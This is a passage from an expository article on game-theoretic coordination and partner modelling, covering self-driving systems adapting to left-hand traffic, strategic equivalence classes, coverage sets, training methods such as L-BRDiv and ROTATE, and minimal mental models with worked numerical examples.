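Shih and colleagues also checked whether people carry conventions from one task to another. They put 23 pairs of people in separate rooms and had them play a version of the first task, with three situations and five tries. After each try, both players saw each other's choice. On the first try, pairs generally did well when there was one good option and worse when there were two. They then played a new task in which one situation had the same two good options as before, and another had two good options that the pair had not seen together. The pairs did much better on their first try at the familiar situation. The task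 gave them no reason to prefer either option, so they relied on precedent, much as Lewis would have expected.

The paper, though, uses "convention" to mean any consistent choice a partner makes where the task allows more than one. Two people who have met once can have such a convention, and so can a partner with an odd private preference. This is much broader than Lewis's idea of a practice shared by a whole population, and closer to an equivalence class.

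### Moving a self-driving system to the other side of the road

In the simplest driving game, a driver who moves from Britain to the US has to change one bit, but companies that have moved self-driving systems between left-hand and right-hand traffic had to change much more. In a 2025 announcement, published by Automotive World as *Wayve demonstrates generalizable AI driving in the US*, the British company Wayve said its system approached its British level of performance after training on 500 hours of American driving, collected over eight weeks. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* adds that the system did poorly at first on American roads, improved fivefold after 100 hours of local data, and reached a fortyfold improvement after another 400.

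The system had to learn road signs, right turns on red, merging onto freeways, four-way stops and unprotected left turns. Several of these look like the later stages of the extended game. A four-way stop, like the bridge, needs some way to decide who goes first. An unprotected left turn crosses the oncoming lane, so the system has to know whether the other car will keep coming. In Britain, the same manoeuvre is a right turn.

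Wayve next moved to Germany, where its system, before any training on German roads, performed three times as well as it had on its first attempt in the US. The system had by then trained on American data, and Germans also drive on the right, so it may have had less to relearn. The greater variety of its training data could also explain the improvement. Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (June 2025) reported that a single model had driven in 90 cities on three continents without retraining.

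Converting a driving system to the other side of the road can take more than mirroring its training images. In *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering*, Mehraban, Glaser and colleagues (2025) used a fairly simple network that predicts steering angles from camera images. They trained one version on American footage as filmed and another on the same footage flipped left to right, then tested both on Australian highways. The flipped version did worse, with predictions that swung between 60 degrees one way and 80 degrees the other, which the researchers attribute partly to reversed signs and lettering. But when they trained both versions further on Australian footage, the flipped version did best, and its mean squared error fell from 930 to 3.5. It had evidently learned something useful about keeping left from the flipped images, along with many errors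 that local data could correct. The experiment measured only steering, not coordination with other drivers.

A system may not need local driving data if it can get the convention from somewhere else. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, started with a simulated driver trained on human driving in Boston. In Singapore, where traffic keeps left, it reached its goal only 42% of the time. They then had copies of it drive together on a map of Singapore, with rewards for reaching the goal and penalties for collisions and leaving the road. Its success rate rose to over 90% without using any recordings of Singapore drivers. Nothing in the reward favoured keeping left. The traffic directions included in the map, along with a penalty for straying too far from the human driving style learned in Boston, seem to have been enough.

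The American company Nuro made a similar claim about Japan. Claims Journal (2026) reports that Nuro did not train its system on Japanese driving data, even though Japan has left-hand traffic and different signs and signals from the US. But Nuro has advertised a data-collection campaign in Japan whose aims include training on left-hand traffic and local norms.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the US, prepared more slowly for London. According to Waymo (2026), local professionals first drove its cars across tens of thousands of miles of the city's roads, collecting data to train its system in a simulated London. The cars also have to learn how the city's emergency vehicles signal. In *How do you teach a robotaxi London?*, Koopman quotes Waymo's chief product officer, Saswat Panigrahi, as saying that sirens differ slightly from city to city and that solid and flashing lights mean different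 things in different places. A car that knew only which side of the road to drive on could therefore misinterpret an ambulance's signals.

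## Knowing enough to act and knowing every best response

In the drivers' game, partners who are equally likely to keep left or right form their own strategic equivalence class, but they don't require a special response, since either side works equally well. The game therefore has three classes but only two responses worth having. The numbers differ because "what an agent needs to know" can mean either every best response to its partner or just one policy that it can be sure is a best response.

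Lauffer and colleagues correctly describe the class as the minimum an agent must know about its partner to compute its *set* of best responses, which is more demanding than finding one. But they also write that, to play optimally in their two-by-three game, the agent must know which of the three classes its partner is in. It needs to know less than that. If it knows that the partner plays D at most half the time, it can safely choose A, without knowing whether A and B are tied.

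### Sharing one best response

Let *P* be the set of policies the partner might have, and BR(*π*) the set of best responses to a partner policy *π*.

- The agent knows every best response if BR(*π*) is the same set for every *π* in *P*.
- The agent knows enough to act if at least one policy belongs to BR(*π*) for every *π* in *P*.

An agent that knows every best response to its partner's policy always knows enough to act, because every policy has at least one best response. However, when best responses are tied, an agent can know enough to act without knowing all of them. For example, a driver whose partner keeps right with a probability of either 0.5 or 0.7 can confidently keep right, since that is a best response in both cases. The two partners still belong to different classes, because keeping left is an equally good response only when the probability is 0.5.

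The weaker condition is harder to work with. Classes never overlap, but the partners for whom keeping right is a best response (*p* of one half or more) overlap with those for whom keeping left is (*p* of one half or less), because the coin-tosser is in both groups. A driver who faces a coin-tosser could therefore know either of two facts, each just enough to act on, and there is no reason to call one of them rather than the other *the* minimum.

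Comparing partners two at a time doesn't work either. Suppose two agents score 1 if they go to the same place. One possible partner tosses a coin to choose between the station and the museum, a second between the museum and the town hall, and a third between the town hall and the station. Any two of these partners share a best response, but no place is a best response to all three. An agent that can't tell them apart might therefore choose badly wherever it goes.

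### Ten places, 1,023 classes

The gap between the two kinds of knowledge can be very large. In the same meeting game with *n* places, an agent that goes to place *k* expects a payoff of *p*ₖ, the probability that its partner goes there. Its best responses are therefore the partner's most likely places and any mixture of them. A partner who chooses the station 40% of the time, the museum 40% and the town hall 20% is in the same class as one who tosses a coin between the station and the museum, because those are the two most likely places for both partners.

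Every non-empty set of places is the set of best responses to some partner, so the game has 2ⁿ − 1 classes, which is the maximum for any game where the agent has *n* pure policies.

An agent can respond well to every partner with *n* pure responses, one for each place, because every partner has at least one place it is most likely to go. Fewer would not be enough, because for each place there could be a partner who always goes there, and the agent's only good choice would be to go there too.

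| Places | Classes | Responses that cover every partner |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 |
| 5 | 31 | 5 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 20 |

With ten places, a label for the partner's class takes almost 10 bits, while the name of one good place takes about 3.3.

The exponential number is a little misleading, because all but ten of the 1,023 classes consist of exact ties. Ties would almost never occur if the partner's probabilities were drawn at random from a continuous range. They are much more common in games with several steps. For example, if two drivers meet twice and one always keeps right, the other's plan for responding to a move to the left has no effect on the payoff, so policies that differ only in that plan always tie.

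### Finding the smallest set of responses

Rahman, Cui and Stone (2023), in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, call a set of policies a coverage set if it contains at least one best response to every possible partner policy. An agent with a coverage set only needs to know which member to use. The set of all policies is trivially a coverage set, so the interesting question is how small a coverage set can be.

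Given a finite list of possible partners and all the pure best responses to each one, the modeller's task is to choose the fewest policies that include at least one best response to every partner. Computer scientists call this the hitting-set problem. Richard Karp included it among the 21 problems he proved NP-complete in 1972, so nobody has an algorithm that solves every large case quickly. A simple shortcut is to keep adding the policy that is a best response to the most remaining partners, but this can produce a larger set than necessary.

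There may be more than one smallest coverage set. Suppose a guide greets a tourist in English, French or Spanish, and both score 1 if the tourist understands. Some tourists understand only English and French, some only French and Spanish, and some only English and Spanish. No single language works for everyone, but any two do, so there are three smallest coverage sets. The choice of set changes what the guide has to find out. A guide who uses English and French must distinguish tourists who don't understand English from those who don't understand French, and can use either language with the rest. A guide who uses French and Spanish must instead distinguish tourists who don't understand French from those who don't understand Spanish.

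The guide loses this freedom if the partner can also be a random mixture of the three kinds. Suppose the tourist is 40% likely to understand English and French, 40% likely to understand French and Spanish, and 20% likely to understand Spanish and English. French then works 80% of the time and the other two languages 60%, so the guide needs French. Rearranging the percentages can make English or Spanish the best choice instead, so the guide needs all three.

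A one-step game is much easier to analyse when partners can randomise freely. Assume that no two of the agent's pure policies earn the same payoff with every partner. The smallest coverage set then consists of exactly those policies that are the *unique* best response to some partner. Any coverage set must include them. They are also enough, because ties for best occur only on the boundaries between regions where one policy is uniquely best, and each region's policy is still among the best on its boundary. An algorithm can therefore test policies one at a time instead of solving a hitting-set problem. The hitting-set problem returns when the modeller considers only certain partners, such as those who never randomise.

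### Why an agent might want to know every best response

All best responses earn the same payoff, but payoffs rarely include everything an agent cares about, so knowing every best response can still help. Suppose the partner is equally likely to go to the station or the museum, and it is raining. An agent that knows only that the station is a best response will wait on a wet platform. If it also knew that the museum is just as good, it could wait indoors with the same chance of meeting its partner.

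If staying dry matters and the modeller knows about the rain in advance, the payoff can include a small bonus for staying dry, which would break the tie and make the museum the only best response. But a reason to prefer one best response over another may turn up only later, for example because the station closes or a new safety rule forbids one of the routes. An agent that knows all its best responses can then pick another without analysing the game again.

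This advantage applies only to ties. If the station was the only best response and it closes, the agent can't infer the second-best place from the partner's class. Two partners who both favour the station are in the same class even if one would otherwise go to the museum and the other to the town hall.

An agent that only has to act needs to know one guaranteed best response, and an agent willing to accept a small loss can manage with even less knowledge. The classes are more useful to someone analysing a game before knowing which best response an agent will prefer. They are also unique, which coverage sets often aren't.

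### L-BRDiv: one training partner for each response

Rahman and colleagues apply coverage sets to ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent cooperates with partners it has not trained with or made agreements with. They argue that the agent's training partners should include one for each policy in a minimum coverage set, so that the agent has to learn every response it might need.

They define a minimum coverage set as one that stops being a coverage set if it loses any member. Their conclusion calls this the smallest set, but the definition doesn't guarantee that. Suppose there are only two kinds of tourist, one who understands English and French and one who understands English and Spanish. English alone covers both. French and Spanish together also cover both, and dropping either would leave one kind of tourist without a response. The pair therefore meets the definition despite being twice as large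 as necessary. (In one-step games where partners can randomise freely, the two ideas do agree.)

In principle, one could start with all pure policies and discard any that is never a best response. There are usually far too many, so the researchers' algorithm, L-BRDiv (Lagrangian Best Response Diversity), searches for *K* useful policies directly. It trains *K* matched pairs of agent and partner policies. Their expected payoffs form a table with a row for each agent policy and a column for each partner policy, where the cell *R*ᵢⱼ is the expected payoff when agent policy *i* plays with partner policy *j*. The matched pairs are on the diagonal.

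The objective is to make the sum of the diagonal cells as large as possible, subject to two constraints:

- Each diagonal cell must beat every other cell in its column by at least a small margin *τ*. Each agent policy is then a better response to its own partner than the other agent policies are.
- Each diagonal cell must also beat every other cell in its row by at least *τ*. Each agent policy then does better with its own partner than with the others.

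The margin rules out duplicates, since two identical policies would produce identical cells. To enforce the constraints, L-BRDiv combines everything into one total:

Σ *R*ᵢᵢ + Σ *α*ᵢⱼ(*R*ᵢᵢ − *τ* − *R*ⱼᵢ) + Σ *β*ᵢⱼ(*R*ᵢᵢ − *τ* − *R*ᵢⱼ),

where the last two sums run over all *i* ≠ *j*. The weights *α*ᵢⱼ and *β*ᵢⱼ are called Lagrange multipliers and can't be negative. Training adjusts the policies to raise the total and the multipliers to lower it. When the policies violate a constraint, its bracket is negative, so its multiplier grows and the violation costs more. Once they satisfy the constraint with room to spare, the multiplier shrinks towards zero. In the experiments, all the multipliers eventually reached zero.

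Two earlier methods, BRDiv and LIPO, use a single fixed weight instead. Rahman and colleagues use a simple game to show why that can fail. Two agents walk to the corners of a grid, and their payoff depends on where they end up.

| | Partner at A | Partner at B | Partner at C | Partner at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent at A** | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| **Agent at B** | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| **Agent at C** | 6 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
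| **Agent at D** | 6 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

The agent needs four policies, one for each corner. LIPO scores a collection by adding up the diagonal cells and subtracting a constant *α* times the sum of the other cells. The full set of four scores 36 − 48*α*, while a collection with two copies of corner A and two of corner B scores 40 − 40*α*, which is higher for every positive *α*. No choice of weight gives the full set the higher score under either LIPO or BRDiv. L-BRDiv rejects the duplicates because they do not meet the required margin.

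In the tests, L-BRDiv found all four corners, as well as all three policies in a small matrix game where the other methods found only two. In Level-Based Foraging, two agents have to collect three objects together, in any of six orders. L-BRDiv found five of the six orders in three runs and four in another. In all three games, agents trained with its partners earned significantly more with unfamiliar, hand-written partners. In a simpler version of the corner game, where agents at different corners earn nothing, every method found all four corners and BRDiv did slightly better.

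However, the researchers obtained these results using important information that nobody would have on a new task. They set *K* to 3, 4, 4 and 6, exactly the number of policies each game required.

The row constraint can also exclude a partner the agent should prepare for. Suppose a skilled partner yields 5 if the agent chooses A and 3 if it chooses B, while a clumsy partner yields 0 with A and 2 with B. The agent needs both responses, but B yields more with the skilled partner than with the clumsy one, so the clumsy partner can't be B's match. Letting the partners randomise doesn't help, because A is the better response to any partner with whom B yields more than it does with A's match.

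### ROTATE and later methods

*ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) drops the fixed list of training partners. Its algorithm alternates between generating a new partner that the current agent handles badly and training the agent to do better. It measures how badly the agent handles a partner by its regret, the payoff a best response would earn with that partner minus the payoff the agent earns.

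To have no regret with any partner, an agent would always have to play a best response, which Wang and colleagues point out may be impossible. Suppose two agents each grab one of two objects at the same moment and succeed only if they take different ones. No single policy is a best response to both a partner who always takes the first object and one who always takes the second. A coverage set for these two partners has two policies, and the agent has to know which to use before it acts.

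Choosing training partners only for the regret they cause can also produce useless ones. In one of the paper's examples, one partner gives a payoff of 5 whatever the agent does, while another gives 1 if the agent chooses well and 0 if it doesn't. Only the second can cause regret, so a search for regret will always select it, though it is the worse partner for everyone. In longer games, a generated partner may learn to ruin the task whenever it isn't playing with its own best response. ROTATE counters this by also rewarding each new partner for what it can achieve with its best response, including from situations that arise only when it plays with the agent in training.

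Wang and colleagues checked this in a game with an explicit sabotage action. Partners generated from plain regret were almost certain to sabotage in over a third of the 341 possible situations, while ROTATE's partners almost never did so. But in three of six tasks, agents did better with new partners after training with moderately helpful partners than after training with partners made as helpful as possible.

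Five of the six tasks were kitchens from Overcooked, a cooperative game in which two cooks prepare soup and earn 20 points per dish. ROTATE had the best average with unfamiliar partners on every task except a kitchen where each cook can do everything alone. There, a method that simply generates the most harmful partners scored slightly higher, 259 to ROTATE's 252. In the Cramped Room kitchen, ROTATE scored 175, compared with 145 for the runner-up and 100 for BRDiv. The comparison didn't include L-BRDiv, so it doesn't show whether ROTATE or L-BRDiv is better.

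ROTATE's agent was still far from having a best response to every partner. With its worst partner in each task, it earned between 34% and 79% of what the researchers estimated a best response would earn.

*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) guards against sabotage differently, by requiring every generated partner to be a best response to at least one policy. In the Cramped Room kitchen, agents from two earlier methods scored 220 to 240 with the partner they trained with (self-play), but 2 or less with a partner that trained separately (cross-play). The agents were standing in front of the plate dispenser to stop their partners from finishing any dishes, though scores like these suggest incompatible conventions. With the new requirement, agents trained to be as different as possible scored 240 in both self-play and cross-play.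 The earlier cross-play scores had made it look as if there was far more to know about partners in this kitchen than there was.

The same approach also showed that an agent trained only in self-play scored 240 with its usual partner but 4.6 with one who walked around the kitchen counterclockwise. The agent had learned to rely on both cooks moving clockwise.

Training partners can leave gaps in what an agent learns even without sabotage. *PopGen* (2026) reports that two common methods generated partners who mostly fetched onions in Overcooked, so the agents trained with them rarely had to fetch onions and didn't do so with new partners either. With PopGen's own method, larger populations of partners were more diverse and raised the team's score when the agent played with its worst unfamiliar partner.

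Most of these methods train a single agent that has to work out its partner's type during play. *ConventionPlay* notes that such an agent may earn less with a particular partner than a policy specialised for that partner, because adapting takes time. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a collection of specialised policies. Its agent infers what its teammate intends to do and selects the most suitable policy. In Overcooked, this agent did better than a single agent trained with all the partners, whether the cooks could see the whole kitchen or only part of it.

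## Simplifying a model of a partner's mind, and what each simplification costs

Strategic equivalence classes group partners by their policies, but people usually explain each other's behaviour by beliefs and goals. A driver who sees a car creeping towards a one-lane bridge may wonder whether the other driver is in a hurry, thinks the bridge is clear or has missed the sign. The answer helps predict whether the other driver will go or wait. If the first driver already knows what the other will do, the reason doesn't affect the payoff.

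Pynadath and Marsella (2007), in *Minimal Mental Models*, used this observation to shorten the list of possible minds an agent has to consider. In their example, a teacher wants to keep order in class and is also planning a picnic. It helps her to know which students dislike each other and which prefer pizza to hamburgers. Knowing their taste in music would hardly help, and each extra detail multiplies the combinations she has to track.

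In their approach, a model of another agent specifies its beliefs, its possible actions and its goals. From these, the modelling agent works out which policy the other agent will follow. It goes through a list of candidate models one at a time and adds each candidate to a shortlist, unless a model already there can stand in for it. There are three alternative tests for a stand-in:

- Behaviour equivalence: both models lead to the same policy.
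- Utility equivalence: the agent loses no expected payoff by responding to the stand-in when the candidate is the correct model.
- Approximate utility equivalence: the agent loses at most a chosen threshold *θ*.

Let *r*(*m*) be the best response that the agent computes for model *m*, and let *U*(*r*, *m*) be the expected payoff of response *r* when *m* is correct. The loss from using *m*′ in place of *m* is then

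*U*(*r*(*m*), *m*) − *U*(*r*(*m*′), *m*).

In the drivers' game, a partner who always keeps right out of habit is behaviourally equivalent to one who does so for fear of a fine. A partner who keeps right 70% of the time and one who does so 90% of the time behave differently, but they are equivalent in utility because keeping right is the best response to both. Partners who keep right 49% and 51% of the time are equivalent only under the third test, and only if its threshold is at least 0.02.

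### A bully with 66 models of a teacher

Pynadath and Marsella tried the tests in a simulated classroom with a bully, a victim, an onlooker and a teacher. The bully decides whether to pick on the victim, and the onlooker decides whether to laugh. The teacher has seven options: she can do nothing, or scold or punish the bully, the onlooker or the whole class. Her policy assigns one option to each of the four combinations of the two students' actions, so she has 7⁴ = 2,401 possible policies.

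The bully wants to keep his own power, win the onlooker's approval and reduce the victim's power. Three weights that add up to 1 describe how much the teacher cares about the power of each of the three students. If the weights vary in steps of 0.1, there are 66 combinations, and these are the bully's candidate models of the teacher. Steps of 0.01 would give 5,151.

For each candidate, the bully goes through all of the teacher's 2,401 possible policies, predicts how he and the onlooker would react to each, and assumes that the teacher will choose the one that suits her best. The researchers repeated this for 66 types of bully, whose own weights also varied in steps of 0.1.

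The behaviour test cut the list from 66 models to 4 for eight types of bully and to 5 for the other 58. Across all 4,356 pairings of bully and teacher, the teacher chose only eight of the 2,401 possible policies. Most policies make no sense for her. For example, she would never punish the bully for leaving the victim alone but let him off for picking on the victim.

The utility test reduced the shortlists further, to between 2 and 4 models. A bully who cares only about hurting the victim can ignore whether the teacher would punish him, but not whether she would punish the onlooker, because he wants the onlooker to laugh at the victim too.

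The table shows how many of the 66 types end up with a shortlist of each size. The last four columns are for bullies who accept losing up to the given share of their expected utility.

| Models needed | Same behaviour | No loss | 10% loss | 25% loss | 50% loss | 100% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 16 | 29 | 52 |
| 2 | 0 | 11 | 45 | 44 | 35 | 14 |
| 3 | 0 | 8 | 13 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
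| 4 | 8 | 47 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 58 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Seven types of bully need only one model of the teacher if they accept a 10% loss in expected utility. They can then stop modelling her altogether, because a bully with one model behaves as if there were only one kind of teacher. Another type still needs four models if he accepts a 25% loss, and he could lose up to half his expected utility by dropping even one of them. Fourteen types need two models even if they accept a 100% loss, because the wrong model can leave them with negative utility. In general, bullies who mainly wanted attention gained less from a detailed model of the teacher.

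The bully has only two actions but needs four models of the teacher, probably because he assumes the onlooker shares his view of the teacher. A wrong model would then change the onlooker's action as well as his own, and two choices for each student make four combinations. This would also explain why a wrong model sometimes increased the bully's expected utility.

The classroom is not a common-payoff game, since the teacher wants to prevent what the bully wants to do. The tests still apply to common-payoff games, because they compare only the modelling agent's own payoffs. The other agent's goals matter earlier, when the modelling agent predicts what the other will do. With a single partner whose policy is fixed, the tests are simpler than in the classroom. No response can beat a best response, so a wrong model never gives the modelling agent a higher payoff than a correct one, and an agent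 with two pure policies never needs more than two models.

### When the shortlist is longer than it has to be

Pynadath and Marsella write that the utility test guarantees a minimal shortlist, meaning that removing any model from it would leave the agent worse off. This is true if the agent faces a fixed partner policy and every model has a unique best response. When best responses tie, the guarantee can fail even with only two models.

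Suppose a driver considers two partners, one who tosses a coin and one who always keeps right. The driver starts with the coin-tosser and adds this model to the shortlist because the shortlist is empty. Both sides are equally good against a coin-tosser, so the driver breaks the tie by choosing left. Against the partner who always keeps right, keeping left would earn 0 while keeping right would earn 1, so the driver adds the second model too.

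The coin-tosser is now unnecessary, because a driver who always keeps right does just as well with a coin-tosser. If the driver had considered the models in the opposite order, the shortlist would have contained only the partner who always keeps right.

One obvious repair is to remove any model on the finished shortlist that another can replace, checking each removal against all the original candidates, not just those on the shortlist. Suppose a partner who always keeps left had come between the other two. The driver would not have added this partner to the shortlist, because keeping left, the response to the coin-tosser, was already right for both. Removing the coin-tosser would then leave the driver with no good response to this partner.

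A careful second pass finds a shortlist from which nothing more can be removed, but it may not be the shortest one possible, for the same reason that a coverage set with no removable member may not be the smallest.

### Why small losses don't produce neat groups

A tolerance for small losses creates a problem even without ties. Suppose the driver accepts a loss of up to 0.1 and might meet partners who keep right 45%, 55% or 90% of the time. The table shows how much the driver loses by responding to one partner as if it were another.

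| Actual partner | Responds to 45% | Responds to 55% | Responds to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Keeps right 45% of the time** | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Keeps right 55% of the time** | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Keeps right 90% of the time** | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

A driver who confuses the first two partners loses 0.1, which is acceptable, and one who confuses the last two loses nothing. But a driver who mistakes the 90% partner for the 45% one loses 0.8. The relation "confusing them loses the driver at most 0.1" is therefore not transitive. It can hold between the first and second partners and between the second and third without holding between the first and third. The middle partner could be grouped with either of the others, and the definition doesn't determine which. Strategic equivalence classes avoid this problem because "has exactly the same set of best responses" is transitive.

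The loss also depends on the direction of the mistake. Mistaking the 45% partner for the 90% one loses only 0.1, an eighth of the loss from the opposite mistake. The length of the shortlist therefore depends on which partner the driver considers first. If it is the 55% partner, keeping right is good enough for all three and the driver needs only one model, but if it is the 45% partner, the driver needs two. Some of the numbers in the last four columns of the classroom table may likewise reflect the order in which the bully considered his candidates.

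### Merging models while still unsure which is right

A more serious weakness of the utility test is that it checks what happens when the agent responds to one model, whereas an agent is often unsure which model is correct and has to weigh several at once.

Suppose a driver models everyone who usually keeps right as someone who always keeps right. The driver meets a partner who has a 60% chance of being someone who keeps right 60% of the time, and otherwise always keeps left. The partner keeps right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the driver should keep left, which matches the partner's side with probability 0.64. Under the simplified model, the partner appears to keep right with probability 0.6, so the driver keeps right and matches with probability only 0.36. Treating "usually keeps right" as "always keeps right" therefore lowers the chance of matching by 0.28, even though the best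 response to both types is to keep right.

An agent can merge models of another agent that produce the same behaviour without changing its own best plan. Zeng and Doshi (2014), in *Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams*, prove this for interactive dynamic influence diagrams, which an agent can use to plan over several steps while tracking what another agent might be thinking. The agent keeps one model from each group with the same behaviour and gives it the group's combined probability. Any member can represent its group, so there are many minimal sets of models, all of the same size.

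Their main example is a game with two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a pot of gold. Each of two agents can open a door or listen. An agent that listens hears a growl, which is an unreliable clue to where the tiger is, and a creak may reveal that the other agent has opened a door. Like the classroom example, this version of the game is not cooperative. Since the other agent can hear six combinations of growls and creaks, one model of what it believes can turn into six after one step, 36 after two and 216 after three.

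Many of these models lead to the same behaviour. An agent that thinks there is a 1% chance that the tiger is behind the left door follows the same plan as one that thinks the chance is 5%. Both listen first, then react the same way to what they hear. An agent that thinks the chance is 50% also listens first but follows a different plan afterwards. Zeng and Doshi identify such overlaps in advance and create a new model only if it would add a new behaviour.

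To tell whether two minds behave alike, the agent first has to work out what each would do, which can take more time than the simplification saves. Zeng and Doshi therefore also tried working out plans for only a few randomly chosen beliefs and assigning the same plan to any belief close enough to one of them. In experiments, this was roughly ten times as efficient as an earlier method that clustered similar beliefs, with a comparable loss in the quality of the agent's decisions.

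They also tested a coarser grouping called action equivalence, which merges all models that call for the same action at the current step. The three agents above would count as one because they all begin by listening. There can never be more groups than actions, and the tiger game has three actions. But merging models with different plans can combine parts of those plans into a sequence that none of the original models would follow. In one example, the planning agent predicted that its counterpart might open the right door, then listen, then open a door again.

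A grouping coarser than behaviour equivalence can also be safe. Marschak (1969), in *Economics of Information Systems*, merges two events if every available action brings the same benefit in both. In the two-by-three game, this rule merges the partner's choices C and E, which are different behaviours but lead to the same payoffs. The merger is safe whatever probabilities the agent assigns, because it leaves every action's expected payoff unchanged.

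### What a fact about a partner is worth

An agent that can't learn everything about its partner has to decide which facts are worth the trouble. Suppose the partner is of type *t* with probability *P*(*t*), and *U*(*r*, *t*) is the expected payoff of response *r* to that type. Learning the type is worth

Σ *P*(*t*) max *U*(*r*, *t*) − max Σ *P*(*t*) *U*(*r*, *t*).

The agent picks the best response to each type separately in the first term, but has to pick one response for all types in the second. The difference is never negative, because an agent that knows the type can always ignore that knowledge.

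Suppose the driver's partner either always keeps right or always keeps left. A driver who knows the partner's side can expect 1. With even odds, a driver who doesn't know it expects 0.5, so knowing the side is worth 0.5. If the odds are nine to one that the partner keeps right, the uninformed driver can keep right and expect 0.9, so knowing the side is worth only 0.1.

The value of information can be very different from the number of bits. In the larger driving game, a driver who has to turn across the partner's lane gains 0.3 from learning whether the partner will turn off first, because a driver who always waits is already right seven times out of ten. Naming the partner's exact destination takes about 3.3 bits, compared with 0.9 for the turn, but the extra detail does not increase the driver's gain. Marschak quotes an example from the engineer Ronald Howard. If you are as likely to lose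 all your money on the stock market as to have whale steak for dinner, the standard engineering measure assigns the same amount of information to both events.

An unreliable source may be useless even if it is usually right. Suppose a passer-by tells the driver which side the partner keeps to and is right 80% of the time. If the partner is equally likely to keep to either side, following this advice raises the driver's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8, a gain of 0.3. If the odds are nine to one that the partner keeps right, the driver should keep right whatever the passer-by says, because that succeeds 90% of the time. The advice would help only if the passer-by were right more often than that.

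Valuing facts one at a time can also be a mistake. For example, if the residents of two villages keep to opposite sides of the road and swap sides every day, a driver who knows only the partner's village, or only which village keeps right that day, still has even odds of choosing the correct side. Knowing both facts raises the probability of choosing correctly from 0.5 to 1.

Economists have long measured the value of information in this way. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed team theory, and Ui (2008), in *Bayesian Potentials and Information Structures*, describes it as the study of organisations whose members share a goal but control different actions and have different information. In today's terms, a team plays a common-payoff game. Ui notes that more information always helps a team but can hurt people with different goals. In a game of chicken, for instance, a driver who sees the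 other throw away the steering wheel has to swerve, whereas a driver who is known not to be looking can't be pressured this way.

Groves and Radner (1972), in *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, define the value of communication as the team's best expected payoff with it minus the best without it. In their model, one manager divides a scarce resource among several enterprises. Each enterprise's manager knows two things about local production that the resource manager doesn't. The resource manager announces a price, and each enterprise manager replies with the quantity that would maximise the enterprise's profit at that price.

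Groves and Radner prove that, with the quadratic production functions they assume, a full report on production would help the resource manager no more than this single number does, even though the report contains more information. The two local facts affect the best division of the resource only through one combination of them, which the manager can infer from the quantity demanded. The enterprise managers still lack information about each other, but the share of the value lost because of this approaches zero as the number of enterprises grows.

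Team theory assumes that an organiser chooses everyone's decision rules together, so members are uncertain about the world but not about each other's rules. An agent who meets a stranger can use the same formula, treating the partner's type as the unknown fact.

### When beliefs and goals still matter

An agent may care about what its partner thinks, not just what its partner does. Pynadath and Marsella mention a teacher who would rather be liked than feared, even if her students obey her either way. They also suggest that a team might benefit when its members share the same beliefs about the current plan, even if this doesn't change their behaviour. They warn that in such cases the behaviour test may merge models that should stay separate, and they introduce the utility test partly for this reason.

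The utility test is only a partial answer, though, because it compares two responses to the same students. If they fear the teacher, she is worse off whether or not she knows it, so her unhappiness appears in both terms and cancels out. Knowing how they feel is useful only if she can do something about it, such as being friendlier, and the test will detect this only if the model includes that option and its effect on her.

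Beliefs and goals also matter when the situation changes. Suppose two westbound drivers wait at the one-lane bridge, one because a sign gives priority to eastbound traffic and the other out of timidity. While the sign is up, nobody needs to tell them apart. If a storm blows it down, the first may go while the second still waits. A policy that specified what each driver does without the sign would distinguish them, but the modeller would have to think of that case in advance.

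Zeng and Doshi avoid much of this difficulty by assuming that the agent fully knows its partner's goals and abilities and is unsure only about the partner's beliefs. They contrast their approach with that of Dekel and colleagues (2006), who count two types as close only if they behave similarly in all strategic situations. This much stricter standard suits an agent that will meet the same partner in many different games.

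Even in a single game, knowing something about a partner's goals can help an agent work out a policy it doesn't know yet. If the bully sees what the teacher does in one of the four possible situations, 343 of her 2,401 policies still fit. If he also knows that she is pursuing some mixture of the three goals in the simulation, at most five fit.

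## What must be known in advance when partners can watch each other

In a game played over time, an agent can learn some of what it needs to know about its partner by watching, so it only has to know the rest in advance. For example, a driver who reaches a one-lane bridge and sees an oncoming car already crossing can wait, without having known beforehand whether the other driver tends to go first or yield.

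Strategic equivalence classes can show how much an agent still needs to know in advance, but they are hard to compute for long games because the number of possible partner policies grows quickly with the length of the game. Lauffer and colleagues avoid listing every policy by starting at the last step and working backwards.

### Working backwards from the last step

In a one-step game, grouping the partner's pure policies by their best responses is enough. For longer games, the algorithm relies on the fact that a best plan is a best next action followed by a best continuation, whatever that action leads to.

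Let *h* be everything the agent has done and seen so far. Against a given partner policy, the value of taking action *a* next is

*Q*(*h*, *a*) = E[*r* + max *Q*(*h*′, *a*′)],

where *r* is the team's immediate reward, *h*′ is the history once the agent has taken *a* and made its next observation, and the maximum is over the agent's next action *a*′. According to a theorem in the paper, two partner policies are in the same valued class at *h* exactly when two conditions hold:

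1. The same next actions are best against both policies, and these actions have the same value.
2. After each of these best actions, and each observation that could follow it, the two policies are again in the same valued class.

The last step has no continuation, so only the first condition applies there. The algorithm finds the classes at that step, uses them to find the classes one step earlier, and works back to the start in the same way.

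Lauffer and colleagues illustrate this with a two-step game that has six classes. The players' first choices determine which of two final situations they reach, and their second choices determine the payoff. Here is another game of that kind, also with six classes. Two players choose A or B at the same time. They go to the north room if their choices match and to the south room if they don't. They then choose A or B again. In the north room, they earn 1 if their second choices match. In the south room, they earn 2 if both choose A and 1 if both choose B. Any other outcome earns nothing.

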